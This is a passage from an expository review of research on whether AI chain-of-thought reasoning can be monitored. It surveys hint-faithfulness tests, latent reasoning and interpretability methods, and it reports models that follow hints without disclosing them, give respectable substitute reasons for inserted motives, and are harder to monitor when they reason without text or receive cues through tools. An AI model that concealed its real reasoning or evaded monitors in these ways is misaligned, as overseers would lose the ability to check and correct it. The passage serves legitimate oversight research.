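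The company has since become less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that better base models and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without text, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over its chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

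A model's control over its reasoning text is the less reliable of the two proxies. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared it with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the evaluation researchers used. A model that can leave a topic out of its reasoning on request won't necessarily do so without being asked.

OpenAI found that follow-up questions can recover some of what the original chain of thought omits. After the model answers, someone asks whether it used the hint, and the monitor reads the new chain of thought. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. The new reasoning helped more than the new answer did, so the models seem to reveal more in their reasoning than in their answers.

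### Reasoning without words

Some models reason in a continuous chain of thought, a series of activation vectors that never become words. In two such systems, Coconut and CODI, the vector from the last layer goes back into the first layer as the next input. Results can therefore return to the early layers without passing through text, which removes the bottleneck behind the necessity argument. A monitor can't read this reasoning unless someone translates the vectors into words.

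Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first tested whether the models need these vectors. They trained small models, with up to about a billion parameters, that used six vectors per question, and then cut the reasoning short. The models nearly always gave the same answer with no vectors on two logic datasets, but they needed the vectors on arithmetic word problems.

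The researchers therefore looked for the expected steps of each arithmetic problem in the vectors. They converted each vector into the ten vocabulary items closest to it, then searched backwards from the answer for each step. For example, if someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, the vectors should yield 30, 40 and 70. Depending on the model, they found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems. They found one of five randomly chosen solutions to other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so the search did not just match any solution it was given.

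When the search could not take numbers from the question, the range fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, because those models stored the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them. The search also found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of the problems that models answered wrongly, so the right working was present but the model used something else.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) examined what such patterns show about the model's reasoning by building a control that went through the same training stages as Coconut but used fixed, learned tokens in place of the recycled vectors. Earlier researchers had seen Coconut's vectors gradually favour the right path through a graph, and had argued from this that it searches several paths in parallel. The control showed the same pattern without the mechanism that was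 supposed to explain it. On arithmetic, it also yielded the expected intermediate numbers more often overall than CODI did.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the vectors, or the control's tokens, and measured accuracy.

| Model | Graph task | Vectors removed | Arithmetic | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

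Both papers found that the vectors were unnecessary for the logic or graph problems and useful for arithmetic. They disagree mainly about what a decoded number shows. A monitor that only decodes cannot distinguish a number that the model calculates and uses from one that it calculates and ignores, so the two explanations are in the same equivalence class. The 65% to 93% figures show that the expected working is usually present, but not how often it produced the answer.

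Dilgren and Wiegreffe partly address this with a second method, in which they change a number in the question and check whether the decoded result changes as it should. For the smaller Coconut model, every step of a solution passed at least one of three such checks in 93% of correctly answered problems, and all three in 67%. This shows that the vectors reflect the calculation. To show that the answer depends on them, someone would have to change the vectors themselves.

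Aswal and colleagues ran the model on a different question, then replaced its vectors with those from the original question. On arithmetic, replacing all the vectors together moved Coconut and CODI strongly back towards the original answer. On the graph task, it had no effect. But strongly amplifying certain directions in Coconut's vectors could still change its answers there, so they treat influence as a matter of degree. The arithmetic result is good evidence that the vectors as a whole mediate the answer in that task, but it doesn't show that the readable numbers are the part that matters. These models learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors are readable at all. A model that developed continuous reasoning from the start might be much harder to decode.

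Written reasoning does not always help a monitor. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained small models with written, continuous or no reasoning to rely on hints, then tested how well monitors could detect this reliance. In mathematics, written reasoning never stated the real reason for the answer, but it still helped monitors, largely because it contradicted the answer. When a hint had changed the answer, the last calculated step disagreed with the answer 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise.

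In everyday question answering, where a model can find plausible support for almost any option, the written reasoning gave monitors no advantage. A classifier trained on the activations at the answer was the most consistent monitor across the models, but it needed examples where the researchers knew whether the hint had changed the answer. It also sometimes transferred poorly to new questions. For one continuous-reasoning model, its score on a second question-answering dataset fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 that guessing would give.

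## Which tests can separate a real reason from a rationalisation?

A classifier trained on known cases can fail on new questions, so a monitor often has to experiment on the case in front of it. The usual experiments change the prompt or the chain of thought and record what happens to the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw the possible routes as a graph:

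```
prompt ────→ chain of thought ────→ answer
   │                                  ↑
   └──────────────────────────────────┘
```

A hint can affect the model's answer through the chain of thought (the mediated path), by bypassing it (the direct path), or both ways. If the hint acts only along the direct path, the chain of thought is a rationalisation.

Jia and colleagues require a faithful chain of thought to be sufficient, complete and necessary. It is sufficient if a reader can tell from it what the answer will be. It is complete if the prompt adds no further information about the answer. It is necessary if changing the text would change the answer. Transcripts can provide evidence on sufficiency and completeness, but testing necessity requires an intervention.

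### Separating the two paths

Planting a hint changes the prompt, and its effect can travel along either path. To separate them, the monitor can pair each prompt with the chain of thought from the other. Suppose it gets these results:

| Prompt | Chain of thought written for | Model gives the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | No hint | 20% |
| Hint | Hint | 80% |
| No hint | Hint | 65% |
| Hint | No hint | 30% |

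The hint raises the rate by 60 points in total. Swapping only the text raises it by 45 points, the effect along the mediated path. Swapping only the prompt raises it by 10 points, the effect along the direct path. The other 5 points appear only when both change together. On these numbers, most of the hint's effect would pass through the text, although mismatched pairs can confuse a model, for example if the text mentions a professor who isn't in the prompt.

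A hint can influence a chain of thought that never mentions it. For example, a hint favouring A might lead the model to quote only the sentences in the passage that support A. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used mediation analysis to find cases of this general kind. They conclude that leaving out the hint makes a chain of thought incomplete, but does not prove it unfaithful. Larger inference budgets also made models mention hints more often, as much as 90% of the time in some settings.

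This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but it is only partly reassuring for monitoring. Selective quotation would produce the answer, but a reader would still not learn that the professor caused it. The monitor therefore has to check both whether the text influenced the answer and whether it mentions what influenced the text.

### What hint tests have found

The first hint tests on chains of thought date from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues reordered answer options to bias models towards one of them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the favoured option, but their explanations never mentioned the reordering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

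In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. A language model then judged whether the chain of thought depended on the hint. By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and model size explained little of the difference.

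The results depended heavily on what counted as an acknowledgement. Young's other method accepted any text that matched keywords for the hint, such as "the professor said", and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| Kind of hint | Judge asked about dependence | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
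| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion was the most acknowledged hint under one method and the second least acknowledged under the other. A model can mention the professor without saying that his opinion affected its answer, and keyword matching doesn't distinguish the two. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is much higher than the 39% from 2025, but this is not good evidence that models became more open, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed.

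What a monitor can detect also depends on whether it reads the chain of thought or only the final answer. A keyword search found references to the hint in 93% of gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young interprets gaps like this as suppression, though a simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, a monitor that reads only the answers would miss the hint.

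Some answers will match the hint by chance, so OpenAI's tests resample each prompt and compare how often the answers match it with and without the hint present. *CRoS* (2026) reduces chance matches by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, since a model is unlikely to guess a specific wrong answer without multiple-choice options.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a person's preferences, such as their politics. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. They then checked whether the chain of thought contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the preference.

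Every model stated this decision less often when identical text came from a tool rather than a user message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated it less often when given raw material than when given summaries. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tools by at most 7 points. These results are worrying for anyone monitoring agents, which get much of their information through tools. But as Gema and colleagues point out, they measured what the models wrote, not whether the answer depended on it.

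### Cutting and corrupting the text

Researchers test whether the chain of thought affects the answer by changing it while holding the prompt fixed. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They studied three models on four sets of problems and kept only cases in which the reasoning made the model much more confident in its answer.

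Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, called the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Many later sentences expressed doubt or announced a check, but cutting them made little difference to the answer.

The researchers also altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed the rest of the text, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier part intact, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%.

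These results are good evidence that the answer is usually available well before the text ends, but weaker evidence that the later steps are only for show. Deleting a real check that found no mistake would also leave the answer unchanged. The fall to 72% also shows that later text can change the answer when that text is wrong enough.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes removing steps, which tests whether the model needs them, from planting errors, which tests whether wrong steps constrain what it does next. To test whether a check in the model's reasoning is real, a monitor could plant a mistake before it and see whether the model catches it. If the answer stays correct but the text never mentions the mistake, the model may have corrected it silently, as some models do with their own errors.

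### Inserting a thought

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted reasons into models' chains of thought. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that the model almost always included. Each insertion was an instruction to leave that item out, with a reason. Some reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans, and others were mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

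Three models produced 45,000 lists. After each of the 30,000 runs with an inserted thought, the model was asked why the item was missing. A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the item, no inserted thought | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Included the item, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
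| Included the item, mild reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Disclosed the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Disclosed the mild reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

Because the researchers wrote the thought themselves and left the request unchanged, the change in the lists shows that text in the chain of thought can change the answer. Text that a model writes unprompted may not have the same influence. For example, a model may follow an explicit instruction to omit Einstein and still ignore its own commentary on a mathematics problem.

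The models often replaced the inserted reason with a respectable one, such as a wish to cover diverse fields. The disclosure rates are somewhat too low because the models were also asked the question in runs where the item was still on the list. If we exclude those runs and assume that all the disclosures came from the remaining ones, DeepSeek-R1's rate rises to about 63% for mild reasons but only to 7% for extreme ones. The main finding therefore still holds for extreme reasons.

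OpenAI, by contrast, found that follow-up questions made models easier to monitor. The two results are compatible, since OpenAI's hints were in the prompt and its monitor gained most from reading the new chain of thought. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the original chain of thought contained the true reason and the later explanation usually hid it. A monitor that has the original chain of thought should therefore not override it with the later explanation.

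### Was the step both necessary and sufficient?

A change in the answer rate is an average over many runs. Often we want to know how frequently a step made the difference within a run, meaning the model gave the answer with the step and would not have given it without the step. Causal theorists call this frequency the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to single steps.

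Let S be the original chain of thought. Let S′ be a version in which someone has replaced one step with an incorrect one and the model has rewritten everything after it. For an answer y,

PNS = P(Y_S = y and Y_S′ ≠ y),

where Y_S is the answer the model would give with S, and Y_S′ the answer it would give with S′. Nobody observes both answers in the same run, so this probability is not identifiable without assumptions. Yu and colleagues prove that two are enough:

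- Exogeneity: setting the text by hand has the same effect as the model writing that text itself.
- Monotonicity: replacing the step never produces y in a run where the original text would not have.

Then

PNS = P(y | do(S)) − P(y | do(S′)).

The runs that give y with S are of two kinds: those that also give y with S′ and those that don't. The PNS is the probability of the second kind. By monotonicity, every run that gives y with S′ also gives it with S, so the first kind has probability P(Y_S′ = y). Subtracting this from P(Y_S = y) gives the PNS, and exogeneity lets us estimate both probabilities from experiments.

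Yu and colleagues use y for the correct answer, but the same calculation works if y is the hinted answer. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 90% of the time when its reasoning contains the sentence "professors are usually right", and 30% of the time when someone replaces that sentence and the model continues from there. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

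Without monotonicity, between 20% (0.9 + 0.3 − 1) and 30% of runs could give the hinted answer under both texts, so the PNS is between 0.6 and 0.7. The range is much wider if the rates are 60% and 50%. The PNS is then 0.1 with monotonicity, but could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 without it. A step with a small average effect might therefore matter in half of all runs, if replacing it often produces the hinted answer in other runs.

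Exogeneity, the assumption that no unaccounted-for factor affects both the text a monitor reads and the model's answer, is more plausible for language models than for most systems. An ordinary model computes its next token from the preceding tokens, so the same text has the same effect whoever wrote it. The assumption fails when the monitor sees only a summary of the reasoning, because the hidden original can influence both the summary and the answer. It also fails when a monitor compares reasoning from different questions without adjusting for difficulty, since a hard question can cause both hesitant reasoning and a wrong answer.

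Monotonicity is more doubtful. A corrupted step can prompt the model to recheck its work and fix an unrelated error. A replacement for the sentence about professors might contain a better argument for the same option. Random sampling can also produce the answer with S′ in a run where S would not have. The two rates refute the assumption only if the answer is more common with the replacement, so rates of 60% with S and 50% with S′ would not reveal a violation.

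Monotonicity isn't needed when the original text always leads to y. Every failure with S′ is then a run in which the step was needed, so the PNS is 1 − P(y | do(S′)). Yu and colleagues rely on this case to shorten reasoning. In one test on school mathematics problems, they cut the average chain of thought from 113.8 tokens to 26.6, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%.

The procedure assumes that a text always leads to the right answer if it does so once, which is a generous conclusion to draw from one run. Another model also judges whether the rewritten solution is coherent. The scores are therefore better evidence of which steps a solution needs than of why a particular model gave its answer.

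Deletion tests can miss a real reason if the model states it twice, because deleting either statement alone may not change the answer, even though together they decide it. The model can also write a deleted reason back in, so Yu and colleagues require the new text to differ in meaning from the part it replaces.

### Measuring the flow of information

Hints and inserted thoughts test only influences that someone has thought of. Jia and colleagues wanted measures that work on any task. They use three kinds:

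- Entropy measures how uncertain a separate model remains about the answer after reading the chain of thought. Low entropy suggests that the text is sufficient.
- Masking prevents the answer tokens from drawing directly on either the prompt or the chain of thought. The Kullback–Leibler divergence then measures how much the distribution of answers changes.
- Gradients measure how strongly a tiny change to each token's internal representation would affect the model's score for its answer. If the prompt accounts for 30% of the total sensitivity and the chain of thought for 60%, the scores for the direct and mediated paths are 0.3 and 0.6.

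A validation test of the entropy and gradient measures compared two models on hard science questions, using only cases where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also ranked as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures.

Masking the chain of thought gave the opposite ranking, possibly because the hint itself states the answer. A model could use its chain of thought to reach the hinted answer and still give the same answer with that text masked, because the hint is enough. The text would then appear unnecessary in the test, even though the model had used it.

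This validation is encouraging but fairly weak. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. The judges also assessed whether the text mentioned the hint's influence, not whether the influence passed through the text.

Masking the prompt stops the answer from drawing on it directly, but the model could still read the prompt while writing its chain of thought. The activations at the chain-of-thought tokens can therefore carry information about the professor that the words don't express, so a perfect score on this test would not show that the words themselves contain the reason.

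### Why a fixed set of tests has a blind spot

In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on all tests of this kind. They consider a detector that applies a fixed family of interventions, such as deleting the hint or editing the text, and records the model's responses. The detector computes a score only from this list of interventions and responses, called the model's profile.

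Their theorem says that if a faithful mechanism and an unfaithful one have the same profile, the detector gives both the same score. The proof takes three steps:

1. The detector's score is g(profile) for some function g.
2. Both mechanisms have the same profile, p.
3. Both therefore get the score g(p), and any threshold puts them on the same side.

The first section's argument about observational equivalence also applies to experiments, so neither a better detector nor more repetitions of the same tests would help. The theorem doesn't establish how often real models contain such look-alikes, but it is a reason to focus on which interventions to use.

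Suppose a model sees a hint that conflicts with the evidence, writes an argument for the hinted option and gives that option. Three mechanisms could explain this:

| Mechanism | Delete the hint and start again | Keep the hint, rewrite the text to favour the other option | Keep the hint, remove the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its text | Evidence's option | Other option | Guesses |
| Follows the hint | Evidence's option | Hinted option | Hinted option |
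| Follows the hint unless the text disagrees | Evidence's option | Other option | Hinted option |

Deleting the hint cannot distinguish between the possible mechanisms. Rewriting the text exposes a mechanism that always follows the hint, but a mechanism that follows the hint unless the text disagrees still looks faithful. Removing the text exposes this second mechanism too. Using more kinds of intervention therefore leaves fewer mechanisms indistinguishable, although someone could design another that passes all three tests.

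Internal evidence can distinguish between mechanisms that respond identically to every change in the text. For example, a researcher could block the direct route from the hint to the answer without changing the text. But she would first have to find that route in the activations, which requires further assumptions.

Mohammad and colleagues also built a detector that tracks activations as the model reasons. They tested it and several others on 14,996 chains of thought from eight models. All the existing detectors became much less accurate on new subjects, models or languages. More than 80% of the instability in detectors' verdicts came from random variation between runs. The activation-based detector was more stable than any other single detector, but it gave no verdict on 51% of cases, and averaging four runs of an ordinary detector was nearly as stable. Access to activations can remove the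 theorem's obstacle in principle, but here it helped little more than averaging in practice.

### Content that a model contains but may not use

Activations can also mislead a monitor by containing information that doesn't affect the answer. Li and colleagues, whose earlier studies appear in the first section, examined this in November 2026. They gave DeepSeek-14B 200 pieces of code to check for security flaws. They then fed the model's analyses back to it and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its activations. The probes predicted whether an analysis identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.

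The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, but classifiers that saw only the words did about equally well. The probes' advantage over those classifiers was also no greater on the model's own reasoning than on analyses by another model, DeepSeek-70B. The probes' high scores therefore don't show that the written steps reflected the model's real computation.

DeepSeek-14B had not written the other model's analyses, so the steps in them could not have caused its earlier answers. Its activations represented those steps because it had just read them. The probes may have succeeded on DeepSeek-14B's own text for the same reason, so we can't tell from their scores whether the model used its stated steps or only processed the words.

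Evidence of causal use has to come from interventions. Li and colleagues removed the direction associated with identifying a vulnerability in 59 cases. This changed 15 verdicts, but in 23 cases they could not read a verdict from both outputs, so it is unclear how many verdicts stayed the same. The removal also eliminated the identification step from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it. This is better evidence of causal use than the probes provide, but it doesn't show that the direction controls only that step.

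The jury of language models whose failure the first section reported had particular trouble recognising wrong analyses. Across three models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, the jury accepted a model's claim that null characters hidden in a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The flaw did not exist, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. Two human experts with the same information agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was difficult but possible.

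In the authority-hint study, the monitor's success did not show whether the model's reasoning was faithful. In a selected set of about 30 cases, 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the authority. The researchers also replaced activations from the hinted run with activations from a run without the hint, and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the correct answer. Mentions of the authority had almost no correlation with the amount restored, but the sample was too small and too selectively chosen for this to be conclusive.

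Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing each link separately: from the computation to the chain of thought, from the chain of thought to the answer, and from the evidence to the monitor's verdict. In their example, a university wants to audit a tutoring assistant. Their results would support using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but would not support showing students the chain of thought as an explanation of how the assistant reached its answer.

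## Does looking inside the model make the explanation unique?

Developers can read any activation in their own models and set it to any value, which gives them much richer evidence than answers or chains of thought do. But an explanation such as "it gave the hinted answer because it recognised a professor" still has to summarise millions of numbers, and several incompatible explanations might pass all of a researcher's tests.

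The field of mechanistic interpretability looks for these statements. It tries to explain a network's behaviour with a simpler algorithm that the network carries out. An explanation therefore has two parts, the algorithm and where in the network it runs.

### Two routes to a mechanism

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, sort the field's methods into two routes.

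The first route starts by locating the behaviour in a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour by itself. Researchers delete everything else and count how often the circuit's output differs from the full network's. If it never differs, the circuit is perfect. They then give each neuron in the circuit a meaning, such as "both inputs are 1". Together, these meanings form an interpretation, which is consistent if each neuron's meaning always follows from the meanings of the neurons that feed into it.

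In the second route, researchers first propose an algorithm, then search for neurons that could hold its intermediate variables. Suppose the proposed algorithm for the hinted question has a variable for who gave the hint. The researchers would run the model on a prompt that cites a student, copy the activations that supposedly hold this variable, and paste them into a run on a prompt that cites a professor. If the algorithm is right, the model should now answer as if a student had given the hint. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

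### Networks small enough to check completely

Each of the two routes raises two questions about uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues answered all four by training networks small enough for the researchers to list the competing explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Question | Result for the XOR network |
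|---|---|
| Is there only one circuit? | 85 circuits were perfect |
| Does a circuit have only one interpretation? | Each had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total |
| Does only one algorithm fit? | They tried two, and both scored 1 on interchange intervention accuracy |
| Does an algorithm have only one location? | The two algorithms had 159 perfect locations between them |

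A neuron in another of their XOR networks shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. Its activation was lowest when both inputs were 1, highest when both were 0, and in between when only one was 1. The neuron computes "not both" if we count activations above −0.003 as "true", and "neither" if we raise the cut-off to 0.321. Both choices lead to consistent accounts of the whole circuit, which had 24 interpretations in all. The researchers knew the exact activations but couldn't determine the right cut-off from them.

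Some competing explanations differ only in harmless ways. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted this second network perfectly. One was "at least one, and not both", and another was "not (both or neither)". These two use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron stands for a statement or its negation, so a monitor could treat them as one. Other differences are more serious. For example, two neurons were equally good candidates for "at least one".

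As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 on the first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the second, excluding networks where the search found none. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid location for an algorithm. The circuit counts are too low, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

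They then looked for conditions that would reduce these numbers. Training one network on several logic gates at once helped, but only up to four gates. Training to a lower error removed a few algorithms at most. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

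In a larger test, they trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Joining any of these to all of the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. These circuits are not very sparse, though, because they keep so much of the network.

These experiments prove that the field's usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation. They are much weaker evidence of how many explanations would fit a language model. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so unsurprisingly many algorithms fit. A language model's far more varied inputs should rule out more candidates, but it also has far more components from which to build alternatives.

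### Competing circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can compare the circuits that repeated searches find. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models and collected 75 circuits.

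The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for only one band also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also found different circuits. The differences between bands are therefore weak evidence that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks members of an equivalence class of circuits.

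They also trained small models that did use different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference, so the negative result is not just due to insensitive methods. The negative result does not rule out differences at particular token positions or inside a component.

This kind of non-uniqueness is fairly mild, because if the circuits are interchangeable, a monitor could be right about what the model computes and wrong only about where. But a monitor could also be right about where and wrong about what. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that one circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour very well and still combine several distinct mechanisms. The size of the units also matters. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components recur across examples but overlap heavily between tasks,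 while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested groups of neurons more thoroughly, building on a demonstration by the company Goodfire. Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from a model, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz chose groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models and gave the models 32 similar two-step questions. Replacing a group's activations with those from asking only the first step (who is the main character?) made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases, while doing the same with random groups never had this effect.

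A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results. In such cases, reporting that "these neurons hold the answer" would be misleading, because a different set would have worked equally well.

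Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that the usual control, doing the same intervention on random neurons, doesn't establish what information the selected neurons carry. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other cities also had almost no effect. These neurons had nearly the same activation on every question. The model needed that constant signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about the particular city.

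### Explanations as surrogates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts such results into a common framework. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard software flagged parts of the salmon's brain as responding to human emotions, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

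In the framework, an explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model that answers questions about the network. A researcher makes three choices:

- the queries the surrogate should answer, with a distribution μ that says how much each one matters;
- the class 𝓔 of admissible explanations, such as circuits or linear classifiers;
- the error measure D, which compares the surrogate's answer with the network's.

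The best surrogate e in 𝓔 minimises the average error

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where the query q is drawn from μ. The task is identifiable if only one surrogate achieves the minimum, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. The four failures that the first section listed can all be stated in these terms.

| Failure | In the framework | What helps |
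|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The chosen surrogate changes with the sample or random seed | More data, and reports of the uncertainty |
| Misspecification | Even the best surrogate has a large error | A different class of explanations |
| Non-identifiability | Several surrogates share the smallest error | A narrower class or more queries |
| Mismatch with the claim | The queries concern something other than what the researcher claims | Queries and controls that test the claim itself |

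Non-identifiability has two sources, with different remedies. The first is underspecification, where the class of explanations is so flexible that many of them fit the data. Suppose someone trains a linear classifier to detect deference from activations with 4,096 entries, using 500 labelled prompts. Infinitely many classifiers will usually fit those prompts perfectly, and they can label a new prompt differently. The main remedy is to restrict the class, for example by penalising complicated classifiers.

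The second source is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. *Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example, adapted here to the hinted question. Let X be 1 if the prompt contains a hint. Two components, A and B, both copy X, and the model follows the hint (Y = 1) if either of them is 1. A researcher considers three circuits and, for each one, sets any component outside it to 0.

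| Experiment | Real model | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Y = X | Y = X | Y = X | Y = X |
| Set A to 0 | Y = X | Y = 0 | Y = X | Y = X |
| Set A to 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = X | Y = 1 |
| Set B to 0 | Y = X | Y = X | Y = 0 | Y = X |
| Set B to 1 | Y = 1 | Y = X | Y = 1 | Y = 1 |

The first row is the usual test of a circuit, and all three circuits pass it. Restricting the class makes things worse here, because a preference for small circuits excludes the correct one and leaves a tie between A and B. No preference that treats the two components alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the model unchanged. The remedy is to make more queries, since setting A and B to 1 in turn rules out both smaller circuits.

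Interchange interventions add queries of this kind, so they distinguish more explanations than deletion does. But Méloux and colleagues still found incompatible algorithms with perfect scores. We also knew which two components to change in the example, but a large network may have backup routes that operate only in some contexts. Finding the experiments that would expose them is an open problem.

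### Comparison with random networks

A researcher can at least check that her method would not find the same explanation in a network that has learned nothing. *Dead Salmons* turns this into a statistical test. She applies the method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and scores how well each explanation fits. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

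With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applied the test to three kinds of information that linear classifiers can read from activations.

Classifiers on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers on random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. In the Pythia-160M model, the word representations explained about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude before any processing. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers slightly improved it, so the final trained layers clearly beat the random ones.

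BERT may still use sentiment despite these results. Words such as "awful" reveal a review's sentiment, and much of that information survives a pass through random layers. The test shows how much the model's training added, which is closer to what a monitor should measure. If a classifier for "the prompt cites a professor" works equally well on a random network, its success is no evidence that the model has learned to use such citations.

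Passing the test does not make an explanation unique. In the example with two routes, "A alone" would easily beat a random network.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

So far the explanations have mostly used neurons as their units. The usual objection is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, although Yavuz notes that Goodfire considers many neurons interpretable as they are. Sparse autoencoders are the most popular way of looking for better units. They rewrite an activation x as

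x ≈ Dz + b,

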